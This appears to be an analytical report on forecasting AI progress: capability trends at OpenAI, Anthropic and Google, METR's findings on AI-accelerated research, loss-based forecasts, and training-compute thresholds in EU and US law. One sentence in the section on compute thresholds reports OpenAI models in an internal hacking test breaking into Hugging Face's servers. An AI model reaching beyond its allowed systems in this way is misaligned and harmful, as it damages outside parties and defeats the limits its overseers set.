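In November 2026 the blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, looked at the best models of each company separately. He found that the overall record sped up in 2024 because OpenAI sped up. OpenAI then held most of the records for a while, so its trend and the industry's were almost the same. Anthropic's trend did not change in 2024. It sped up in late 2025, again by a factor of about two, and was roughly straight before and after the change. Since Anthropic had been improving slightly faster to begin with, it then caught up with OpenAI and took the lead.

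People had attributed the first break to reasoning models and the second to AI systems that help with AI research. nostalgebraist objected that if a new cause had come on top of the old one, the industry should now be improving four times as fast as before 2024. Instead, two companies had each sped up once, by similar amounts, at different times. The simpler explanation is that Anthropic began large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI.

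Epoch AI's scores allow a rough check. The rates below are this report's own calculations, each from the first and last model named.

| Company | Earlier rate, points a year | Later rate, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2.0 (GPT-4 to GPT-4o of August 2024) | 15.6 (o1-mini to GPT-5.5 Pro) |
| Anthropic | 12.4 (Claude 2 to Claude Sonnet 4.5) | 22.4 (Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Fable 5) |
| Google | 20.1 (Gemini 1.0 Pro to Gemini 1.5 Pro of September 2024) | 17.7 (that model to Gemini 3 Pro) |

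The dates and Anthropic's factor of 1.8 support nostalgebraist's view. OpenAI's rate appears to have much more than doubled, because the company barely improved its best score between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. Counting GPT-4.5 as the end of the earlier period raises its earlier rate to 5.8 and lowers the factor to 2.7. Google's models show no clear break, perhaps because Google started far behind and was catching up throughout.

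The industry's record doesn't show a second doubling in the public data either. It rose by 14.8 points a year from o1-mini to GPT-5 and by 14.9 from GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5. But these rates depend on where the period is split. Splitting it at GPT-5 Pro, released two months after GPT-5, gives 12.8 and 18.2 (own arithmetic).

Anthropic's timing is a difficulty for the idea that a single recipe spread. Its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025, well before its trend changed. That model scored 7.5 points more than its best model from four months earlier, but progress over the next seven months was slower than before, so the faster rate seems to have come after the initial jump. nostalgebraist's explanation could still be right if the faster rate came from the scale of reinforcement learning rather than its first use, but the public scores can't show when Anthropic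 reached that scale.

### AI speeding up AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about the second break. METR had access to Anthropic's staff and internal data, including unreleased models' scores. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that progress has been about twice as fast since October 2025 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the increase.

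Faster progress led the forecasters at the AI Futures Project to move their dates earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) quote METR's guess that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, and convert it to a 1.7-fold increase in the pace of progress, which is more than they had expected so soon. They all now expect AI that can replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose previous forecast was the earliest among them, had given it an even chance of arriving before 2029.

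Much of the argument rests on models that the public can't examine. According to Mowshowitz, the public models alone could fit a single jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos, a larger family of models, with no change in the rate afterwards. Adding the internal models rules that out. dprkay (2026) replotted the scores in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that they also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a rate 1.63 times the earlier one. Part of the measured doubling would then come from a one-time increase in model size, leaving less for AI research assistance to explain.

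Anthropic removed most of METR's strongest evidence to keep competitors from learning from it, so others can't weigh it. METR says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its researchers remain quite uncertain about it.

OpenAI's figures give some reason to doubt that AI has nearly doubled the pace of research at Anthropic. OpenAI's models aren't far behind Anthropic's, so a similar effect should be visible there. But Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's researchers increased their use of AI tokens by about 900% from July to November, while the number of experiments per researcher almost stopped growing. However, the supply of chips may limit how many experiments each researcher can run, and better-chosen experiments could speed up progress even if researchers don't run more of them.

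AI assistance does not explain the first break well, because coding agents in 2024 were too weak to do much research. Even in spring 2026, Todd judged in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. If METR is right, the effect must have either grown quickly after that or been larger inside Anthropic than outsiders could see.

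The two explanations lead to different forecasts for 2027. If one recipe is spreading, each company should speed up once, and OpenAI's rate should stay near 15 points a year unless it finds something new. If AI is speeding up research, companies that have already sped up should do so again. A second speedup at OpenAI would be the more informative result, because OpenAI has used large-scale reinforcement learning since 2024 and can't be catching up on it. However, a recovery in its pretraining could raise scores in much the same way.

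## Forecasting from prediction loss

Forecasters who distrust compute-based rules could use pretraining loss instead. A company can measure loss on the same text for years, even as it changes model size, data and training method. Epoch AI based a 2023 forecast, the Direct Approach, on loss. In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic published several years of their loss figures, so outsiders can now check how closely loss correlates with ability.

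### How many tokens give a model away

The Direct Approach is based on a guessing game, which Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting* explains step by step. A judge reads a scientific text one token at a time and tries to tell whether a scientist or a language model wrote it. The more tokens the judge needs to be 90% sure, the closer the model's writing is to a scientist's. Epoch AI assumed that a model is as good at science as scientists are if nobody can tell its papers from theirs. It also assumed that AI able to automate science would transform society.

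The link to loss comes from an ideal judge, who knows how likely the scientist and the model each are to write any given token. A model's loss on human text, L, includes the part E that even a perfect predictor would have. The difference L − E is also the average amount of evidence in each token. Every token of human text raises the judge's log-odds that a human wrote it by L − E on average. A judge who starts at even odds is 90% sure when the odds reach 9 to 1, so (own derivation)

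tokens needed ≈ ln 9 / (L − E) ≈ 2.2 / (L − E)

With the corrected constants for DeepMind's loss formula, an ideal judge would need about 12 tokens to tell Gopher's text from human text, and about 14 for Chinchilla's (own calculation).

The forecast then goes through these steps:

1. Multiply the number of tokens by a slowdown factor, because people need more evidence than an ideal judge. Epoch AI did not measure this factor. It used a range of guesses and described an experiment that could narrow it.
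2. Choose how long the model has to fool the judge. Epoch AI suggested the length of an average scientific paper.
3. Work back to the loss the model needs, and use Chinchilla's scaling law to find the training compute that reaches it.
4. Remove the part of the resulting range that developers had already passed without producing transformative AI. The largest training run at the time took about 10²⁵ operations.
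5. Project spending, hardware prices and algorithmic progress to find when a developer could afford the rest.

The result was a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2025, 50% by 2033 and 79% by 2100.

### What moves the date

Suppose a paper has 10,000 tokens and a human judge needs ten times as many tokens as an ideal one. The ideal judge must then need 1,000 tokens, which corresponds to an avoidable loss of 0.0022, about a seventieth of Chinchilla's. Even when training compute C is split optimally between model size and data, avoidable loss falls only as C^−0.178, so reaching 0.0022 takes 1.5 × 10³⁴ operations with the methods of 2022. The next table changes one assumption at a time. Its dates assume that effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations in March 2023. All of these figures are this report's own arithmetic, which is far simpler than Epoch AI's model,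 where every input is a range.

| Assumptions | Training compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens, judge ten times slower than ideal, corrected constants | 1.5 × 10³⁴ | late 2031 |
| The same with hundredfold overtraining | 8.0 × 10³⁴ | mid-2032 |
| The same with a paper of 20,000 tokens | 7.1 × 10³⁵ | mid-2033 |
| The same with DeepMind's published constants | 1.1 × 10³⁷ | mid-2034 |
| The same with an ideal judge | 5.9 × 10³⁹ | early 2037 |

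The compute requirement grows as the 5.6th power of the number of tokens an ideal judge needs. Doubling the length of the paper multiplies the compute by 49, and a tenfold change in the slowdown factor multiplies or divides it by about 400,000. Convergence Analysis tried different values in Epoch AI's interactive model and also found the date fairly sensitive to both the paper's length and the slowdown factor. The errors in DeepMind's published constants delay the date by almost three years in this example, and Convergence Analysis likewise reports that correcting them makes Epoch AI's date earlier.

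### Objections to the Direct Approach

Epoch AI presented the compute requirement as an upper bound, since an AI system may become useful long before it writes like a person, just as chess programs beat grandmasters without playing like them. OpenAI's figures suggest that the bound is loose. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a loss of about 0.76 on the company's own code, and that OpenAI expects later models to reach 0.68. If they do, at least 0.08 of the earlier model's loss was avoidable, and an ideal judge could tell its code from human code within about 27 tokens (own arithmetic: 2.2 / 0.08), even though the model was already doing research.

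The bound might also be too low. A model could write a convincing paper with invented results, and a judge who sees only the text can't tell whether anyone carried out the experiments. Chinchilla's constants describe web text, so applying them to scientific papers also assumes that the same relationship holds there. Epoch AI saw no reason why it shouldn't.

In practice, nobody could confirm from a measured loss that a model had reached the target, an avoidable loss of 0.0022, because the standard error of E is 0.03, about 14 times as large. DeepMind's published value of E and the corrected one differ by 0.127, which is most of Chinchilla's avoidable loss. E is also only the value at which one family of fitted curves levels off, and it may not equal the true unpredictability of human text.

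### The recipe inside the Direct Approach

The Direct Approach avoids Cotra's comparison with the brain, but it still depends on the training recipe. Chinchilla's law assumes that developers divide compute optimally between model size and data. They stopped doing that in 2023, although hundredfold overtraining moves the date in the example by less than a year. The projection of algorithmic progress affects the date more. Epoch AI started from its estimate for computer vision, 0.4 orders of magnitude (about 2.5-fold) a year, then adjusted it for other kinds of model and set a maximum. The estimates of 3-fold or 10-fold a year for language models would give earlier dates.

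The forecast doesn't account for reinforcement learning or inference compute. The judge in the game compares human text with what a pretrained model would write, so nothing a developer does after pretraining can change the forecast. This was a reasonable description of how language models improved in early 2023, but by the end of 2024 it left out the main source of OpenAI's progress.

A forecaster can skip the steps that involve compute and extrapolate the trend in loss over time. This replaces the scaling law and the estimate of algorithmic progress with the assumption that companies will keep improving pretraining as they have before.

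### OpenAI's thirteen models

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 models the company had trained since GPT-3.5 and of one unreleased model. OpenAI measured all of them on the same held-out part of its own code. Pachocki considers this loss the quantity to track because he regards most other techniques as ways to harness the intelligence that comes from pretraining.

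GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-5.2 came almost three years after GPT-4 but was hardly better. Of the models in between, only the very large GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, at 0.876. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and dropped below 0.8 within the year.

Cotra, Denain and their METR colleague Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses of the 13 released models. The loss falls by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Other ways of fitting the trend give a factor of roughly four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). The second line covers only nine months, so its slope is less certain than the existence of a break.

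Scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Every tenfold increase in effective compute removes the same proportion of the avoidable loss, so the loss falls by less each time as it approaches its floor. With the exponent of 0.178 and 10.7-fold growth a year, each year's fall would be about two thirds of the previous year's (own arithmetic).

Some of the shape could come from how OpenAI measured the loss. Toby Ord suspects an artefact, and OpenAI says its held-out data set is small. Ord also objects that recent models train on more code, so a test on code may exaggerate their general improvement. Mowshowitz also mentions that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. A tokenizer that cuts the same text into fewer, longer tokens raises the loss per token even if the model predicts the text just as well. If the new tokens were 5% longer, GPT-4o's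 0.904 would be about 0.861 in the old units, and part of the flat stretch after GPT-4 would disappear (own arithmetic with an invented 5%). The tokenizer change can't explain the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

### A backlog of research and compute

The blogger gw thinks that public information explains most of the jump and criticises METR's analysis for leaving this explanation out. In gw's account, OpenAI spent two years trying and failing to scale up pretraining. Its researchers kept finding improvements and the company kept adding chips, but neither had much effect on its base models. Around March 2026, close to METR's break, OpenAI finished a model internally named Spud. Greg Brockman, the company's president, described it as two years of research coming to fruition at once.

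gw argues that OpenAI then used up its surplus compute in a few increasingly large training runs, some of which may have overlapped. The labels on OpenAI's chart suggest five to six months between Spud and GPT-6.2. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months, so there was enough time. Ordinary work by human researchers would be enough to produce the whole jump. gw calls this explanation "the null hypothesis to beat", but doesn't claim that it is certainly what happened.

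OpenAI's figures give this account some support. GPT-4's loss was 0.91 and a later model's was 0.76, so at least 0.15 of GPT-4's loss was avoidable. Given 10.7-fold growth in effective compute and the exponent from DeepMind's experiments, the loss should have fallen by at least 0.11 between GPT-4 and February 2026. METR's line falls by about 0.06 (own arithmetic). The slow years therefore look at least as unusual as the fast ones. The exponent comes from web text rather than OpenAI's code, but the shortfall would be larger if the lowest achievable loss were below 0.76.

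OpenAI may also have chosen not to lower its models' prediction loss during part of this period. GPT-4o matched GPT-4's loss with about a ninth of the parameters, by outside estimates. Better methods had made the model cheaper instead of better at prediction. A loss series for models on sale depends on how large a model the company wants to serve, which is again a choice of recipe.

If the backlog explains the break, the fast decline should end once OpenAI has used the stored-up research and chips, but if AI systems now do enough of the research to speed it up, the decline should continue. Pachocki leans towards expecting more progress and writes that an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects AI to contribute to those advances.

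OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at a rate of 0.156 a year, but 2.7 years at 0.022 a year (own arithmetic). The actual time is probably between the two, because a return to the slowest rate is unlikely if that rate came from two years of failed scaling.

### Anthropic's loss curve

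If AI assistance were speeding up pretraining everywhere, other companies' losses should show it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve on 4 December 2026. It runs from Claude 1 in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than the others and a clearly higher ability score than Claude Fable 5.2, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Each company tests its models on its own code, so only the slopes of their loss curves are comparable.

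After Kaplan's post, METR added a comparison with Anthropic, whose loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks part of the difference may be because OpenAI's loss was nearly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. That fits gw's account of trouble at OpenAI, but the account doesn't explain why Anthropic's loss, which hadn't flattened, also began to fall a little faster. So some of OpenAI's acceleration may have a cause that both companies share.

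Larger training runs don't seem to be the main reason losses fell at Anthropic. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including those that set new records, each took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far less. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4, from mid-2025, took 5 × 10²⁶. A forecaster who expected record losses to need record training runs would have been wrong about Anthropic. OpenAI hasn't published comparable figures for its 13 models. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, says he would like to see OpenAI's losses plotted against training compute. That graph would show how much of the fall came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

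### Loss broke its trend but the ability indices did not

The Epoch Capabilities Index shows no break in early 2026 to match the one in OpenAI's loss. As nostalgebraist noted, OpenAI's scores began rising faster in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. The METR Capability Index shows no break in early 2026 either.

GPT-4.5 had a loss 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and scored 10 points higher, or about 360 points per unit of loss. At that rate, the old decline in loss of 0.022 a year would add 8 points a year, close to the trend before reasoning models. The new decline of 0.156 a year would add 56 points a year (own rough arithmetic), but the record score has risen by only about 15 points a year since late 2024.

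Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offered an explanation in a METR research note, described by Techkoll, on 5 December. Models differ both in their loss and in how well they use additional output tokens. A model that gets better at using those tokens can improve on benchmarks while its loss hardly changes, and both indices let models write as much as they need. If they are right, most of OpenAI's gains from 2024 came from longer and better reasoning, and a larger share came from pretraining in 2026. METR calls this a possible explanation, and its notes go through less review than its reports.

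The explanation fits the history of reasoning models well, but it doesn't fully account for a straight line. If the use of output tokens had kept improving at its old rate while the loss fell seven times faster, the indices should have sped up. They stay straight only if improvement in the use of output tokens slowed at about the same time. This could have happened if OpenAI moved researchers and chips from reinforcement learning to pretraining, or if the easy gains from reinforcement learning had run out. Either would matter to a forecaster, but the loss series can't show which is true.

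The scales may be part of the problem. The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to reaction time, which is related to human intelligence, but not linearly. It also says that the size of one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index depends on modelling assumptions, as with IQ. So we can't assume that intelligence grows seven times faster when loss falls seven times faster, or that a straight line on the index means steady progress.

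### Ability at the same loss

The weak link between loss and ability is clearest in models with the same loss. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists examples from Kaplan's post. Their scores are from AECI, a variant of the Epoch Capabilities Index, so they can differ slightly from the public index's scores.

| Model | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
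| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points in score. At GPT-4.5's ratio of score gain to loss reduction, a difference of 0.002 corresponds to less than one point, so a forecaster who used loss alone would have put o3 at about 128 (own arithmetic). Loss also gives the wrong ranking, because GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss in the table but scored 12 points less than o3. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 had almost the same loss on Anthropic's test but scored 130, 133 and 140.

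Lorica credits reinforcement learning with much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3. The exact share is hard to determine because, as Epoch AI points out, developers increased reinforcement learning and inference compute over the same few months, while their models also began to write out their reasoning. Kaplan reports that at Anthropic, too, large-scale reinforcement learning raised ability a great deal, though it hardly changed the loss.

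Loss is also an average over all tokens, most of which are easy to predict or don't matter for solving a problem. Suppose one token in a hundred is a decisive step in an argument, and a better model gives the right step a probability of one half instead of one tenth. The average loss falls by only (2.30 − 0.69) / 100 ≈ 0.016 (own arithmetic). Conversely, Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, gives the example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have an infinite loss but could be as capable as any other.

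### How fast ability rises without lower loss

Ivanov measured how much more capable open-weight models have become at a fixed loss. He used 19 reasoning models with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters, released between January 2025 and July 2026. For each one, he measured the base model's loss on text newer than its training data and corrected for differences between tokenizers. He then fitted a formula that predicts the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from that loss and the release date.

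The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. When two models have the same loss but were released a year apart, the later one scores 6.9 points higher on average, with a 95% interval of 4.8 to 9.0. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period. Scores at a fixed loss therefore rose 52% as fast as the scores of the best open models, with an interval of 35% to 75%.

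Ivanov repeated the measurement on web text, computer code and a mixed collection, and the result hardly changed. This weakens Ord's objection to testing on code, at least for open models. Using only one company's models changed the estimate more, but 52% stayed within the error range each time.

The 6.9 points include the effect of everything that improved over time except the loss. Reinforcement learning is probably the largest part, but the figure would also include the effects of longer answers, better fine-tuning data and imitation of stronger models. The remaining 6.4 points a year (own arithmetic) accompanied lower loss. That is close to the 6 points a year for models that came before reasoning models, but the similarity may be a coincidence because the two figures describe different models and periods.

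Ivanov isn't sure that his result carries over to the leading closed models, and OpenAI's history gives reason for doubt. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress between GPT-4o and o3 happened at a fixed loss, but pretraining improved quickly in 2026. The split between gains from pretraining and gains at a fixed loss depends on where a company puts its effort. The 52% figure is an average over a year and a half in which open developers made both kinds of gains, so it would be a poor guide to a period in which they concentrated on one.

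### What a forecaster can get from a loss curve

Loss is most useful inside a company, before a large training run. Kaplan calls it an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, so a developer can plan a base model with some confidence. Outsiders can use a published series of losses to see when a company's pretraining improves or stalls, but they can't use loss to rank companies. A low loss in an unreleased model is an early sign of a better product.

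A model's loss doesn't show which abilities it will have. Eliezer Yudkowsky said of OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI extrapolated its expectation for losses of 0.68 to 0.70 from what happened at higher losses, and it gives no method for predicting what a further fall of 0.06 would add.

Even a correct list of abilities at each loss would go out of date. At Ivanov's rate, a list made two years ago would underestimate a new model with the same loss by about 14 points, and between GPT-4o and o3 the error grew by 22 points in about a year (own arithmetic). A forecast that converts loss into ability therefore needs to include the date of the conversion, the later training it assumed, and an estimate of improvements since then.

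## Laws and safety rules that use training compute as a measure of risk

Regulators also have to estimate a model's ability from its training compute. Forecasters need these estimates to be right on average, but regulators need them to be right for individual models, preferably before anyone uses the models. Since 2023, lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have mostly relied on a fixed number of training operations. Developers whose models exceed that number have extra duties, such as testing the model for serious risks or reporting incidents.

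### Why lawmakers chose compute

A developer can estimate training compute before training starts from the number of chips and the length of the run. Nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists, and by then it may already be able to do harm. In July 2026, according to KQED, OpenAI models that had been told to hack during an internal test broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face.

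Training runs that use more compute also cost more, so a high threshold keeps universities and small companies outside the rules. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁵ operations cost about $14 million and 10²⁶ about $140 million (our own calculation, using round prices).

Such a threshold is based on the assumption that more training compute makes a model more capable, and that greater capability makes serious harm more likely. Caputo (2025) points out in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that the laws largely assume larger pretraining runs are the way to more advanced AI. This assumption amounts to a scaling law with the training recipe held fixed. California's law, for example, defines catastrophic risk by what a model might do, such as evade its developer's control, but defines frontier models by their training compute.

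### The thresholds and what counts towards them

| Rule | Threshold | Compute that counts | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Pretraining, synthetic data, fine-tuning and other work to raise ability before release | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ | Training, with no further detail | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ | The original run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes | In force since January 2026 |
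| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Training; the legislature's first version also covered some distilled models | Signed in December 2025, due to take effect in January 2027 |

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will exceed this threshold, but can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using criteria such as test results and number of users. These duties began in August 2025, and under the Act's timetable the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

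The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 added a lower threshold of 10²³ operations. A model trained with more compute than that normally counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

The 2023 US executive order required companies to report their training plans and safety tests to the government. It set a separate threshold of 10²³ operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which shows that its drafters expected the danger of a given amount of compute to vary by field.

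*California SB 53* (California Legislature, 2025) adds a test of company size. According to a July 2025 California Assembly analysis, a committee added a revenue threshold of $100 million a year to protect startups. The legislature later raised it to $500 million and, according to a second Assembly analysis, dropped a requirement that independent audits begin in 2030. Only developers above the revenue threshold must publish a safety framework, but smaller developers with a frontier model must still report serious incidents. The law also requires the state's technology department to recommend every year, starting by 1 January 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model.

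New York's legislature first set a threshold that combined 10²⁶ operations with a compute cost of over $100 million. Its bill also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Hochul signed the bill on condition of amendments that brought it closer to California's law. Illinois has since passed a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

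### The same ability below a threshold of 10²⁵

Suppose a regulator sets a threshold of 10²⁵ training operations because of what a compute-optimal model trained with that much compute can do. At Chinchilla's ratio, the model has 289 billion parameters and 5.8 trillion training tokens. The table shows the compute needed for the same ability as the developer makes successive changes to the recipe. The calculations in this example are our own.

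| Recipe | Training compute for the same ability | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.0 × 10²⁵ | 100% |
| Pretraining method three times as efficient | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 33% |
| Also tenfold overtraining | 5.3 × 10²⁴ | 53% |
| Also reinforcement learning | 9.0 × 10²³ | 9% |

A gain of 2 to 4 times, roughly the estimate for Chinchilla's rule at PaLM's scale, would put the figure in the second row between 2.5 × 10²⁴ and 5.0 × 10²⁴. Without the more efficient method, tenfold overtraining would raise the compute requirement to 1.6 × 10²⁵ and hundredfold overtraining would raise it to 5.5 × 10²⁵, so the threshold would cover models less capable than the regulator intended.

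The last row uses DeepSeek's figures for R1, whose reinforcement learning added 18% to training compute and raised its score as much as 7 to 30 times more pretraining would have. The table uses a factor of 7, but with a factor of 30, the same ability would need only 2% of the threshold. These savings may not simply multiply together, and the factor for reinforcement learning comes from very few models, so the table shows only the direction and rough size of the change.

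Counting reinforcement learning makes little difference at R1's 18%, but a large one when developers use as much compute for it as for pretraining. A model that uses 6 × 10²⁴ operations for each totals 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold, although its pretraining alone is well under. California's definition names reinforcement learning. The European wording is broad enough to include it, and probably also the answers the model generates during training.

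Distillation is harder to handle because the smaller model may inherit much of the larger model's ability, while the compute that produced that ability is counted toward the larger model. If the 289-billion-parameter model writes a trillion tokens and a 30-billion-parameter model trains on them, the writing takes 5.8 × 10²³ operations and the training takes 1.8 × 10²³. Even with both counted, the smaller model is at 8% of the threshold. New York's original clause on distillation addressed this directly, but a developer could avoid it by staying below its $5 million limit.

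None of the four rules counts the compute used to generate answers for users, so a model just below a rule's threshold stays below it even if each answer takes 41 times as many operations as before.

Some models already seem to fall on the wrong side of compute thresholds for their capabilities. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4's training compute is above the European threshold and Kimi K2 Thinking's is below it, although Kimi's time horizon is ten times as long. GPT-5 and Grok 4 have similar time horizons, but GPT-5's estimated 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations are below California's threshold, while Grok 4's estimated 5 × 10²⁶ are five times the threshold. The range of estimates for GPT-5 extends to 2 × 10²⁶, so it could be above California's threshold by OpenAI's own records.

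### Hooker against thresholds, Heim and Koessler for a first filter

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that thresholds like these are short-sighted and likely to fail, because the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed number to capture. For example, the much smaller Llama 3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B a year later, though it took about 7.2 × 10²³ operations to train, compared with Falcon's 3.8 × 10²⁴, or about a fifth as many (own arithmetic). She also noted that no model in public use then met the American threshold, so the order was aimed at expected risks from future models rather than harms from existing ones. She recommended thresholds that move with the field, combined with other measures of risk.

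In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but defend it as a first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look. Decisions about safety measures would then be based on tests of the models themselves. Compute is a suitable filter because developers can calculate it early and at little expense, outsiders can check it to some extent, and developers can't evade the threshold without giving up compute that would improve their models.

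Hooker's examples mostly compare a newer model with an older one. Among models built at the same time with the same recipe, more compute still goes with more ability, as the scores of Meta's three Llama 3.1 models show. A compute filter can therefore work when a regulator introduces it but get worse every year. If methods improve threefold a year, the ability that took 10²⁵ operations when the EU Act came into force in August 2024 needed about 8 × 10²³ by December 2026 (own arithmetic: 3^2.33 ≈ 13).

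Missing a dangerous model is worse than catching a harmless one, because the harmless model only means paying for an unnecessary evaluation, while the dangerous one may never be evaluated. Better training methods cause dangerous models to be missed by letting developers build them with less compute. A regulator who takes Heim and Koessler's argument seriously should therefore prefer a low threshold and lower it over time.

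The objection to a low threshold is its cost to small companies. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, criticises a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he puts leading models at about 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the threshold. Sam McCandlish said in December that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶, which suggests that the gap is often less than a factor of ten. A revenue test would answer part of Sacks's objection, but it would also exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

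*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert report on which California based SB 53, concluded that training compute was the most attractive cost-based threshold but was best used in combination with other measures.

One of compute's main advantages is that outsiders can check it, but the American laws make little use of this. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California and New York put duties only on developers, whereas SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, also covered the companies that supply computing power. Those companies could have confirmed the size of a training run.

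### Ord on inference compute

In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), Toby Ord distinguishes between inference compute used when customers run a model and inference compute used inside the company during training. He argues that if the first kind grows quickly, governance based on training-compute thresholds will fail, because the same model can be harmless with little compute per answer and dangerous with a lot. But he also argues that stolen or openly published models would then matter less, since few people could afford to run them at full strength.

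The second kind of inference compute includes what is used to generate a model's answers during reinforcement learning and the text it writes for other models to learn from. A law can count this compute, and the European Act explicitly includes compute used to generate synthetic data. Ord considers its effects more ambiguous. It might restore something like the old relation between training compute and ability, or let a company improve its models repeatedly by training each one on the best output of the one before.

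The gap between GPT-5.5 and its quick version fits Ord's point about compute per answer, though longer answers probably don't explain all the progress small models have made since o3.

### How many models cross the line

A threshold also determines how many models a regulator has to examine. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that by the end of 2028, 103 to 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations and 45 to 148 will exceed 10²⁶ (90% intervals). It also forecasts that the number of new models crossing each threshold will rise each year.

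Epoch AI had counted just over 30 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025. Reaching the forecast would take an average of 21 to 79 new models a year, compared with about 13 a year since GPT-4 (own arithmetic). That is possible if training compute keeps growing, but the 2026 figures from Anthropic make the forecast for 10²⁶ FLOP look less reliable. If a leading company can set records with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, the number of models above that threshold won't necessarily grow as models become more capable.

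Outside counts are also uncertain because they depend on estimates. Vladimir Nesov, a blogger who estimates training compute from prices and hardware, had put Anthropic's Opus 4 models at about 3 × 10²⁶ operations. In a reply on *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), he says he now thinks some of them took less than 10²⁶.

Kumar and Manning also considered a relative threshold, which covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. This keeps the regulator's workload manageable, but a model can fall below the threshold when someone trains a larger one, even though it is just as dangerous as before. Relative thresholds suit rules about new and unknown abilities better than rules about a known danger, such as help with making a biological weapon.

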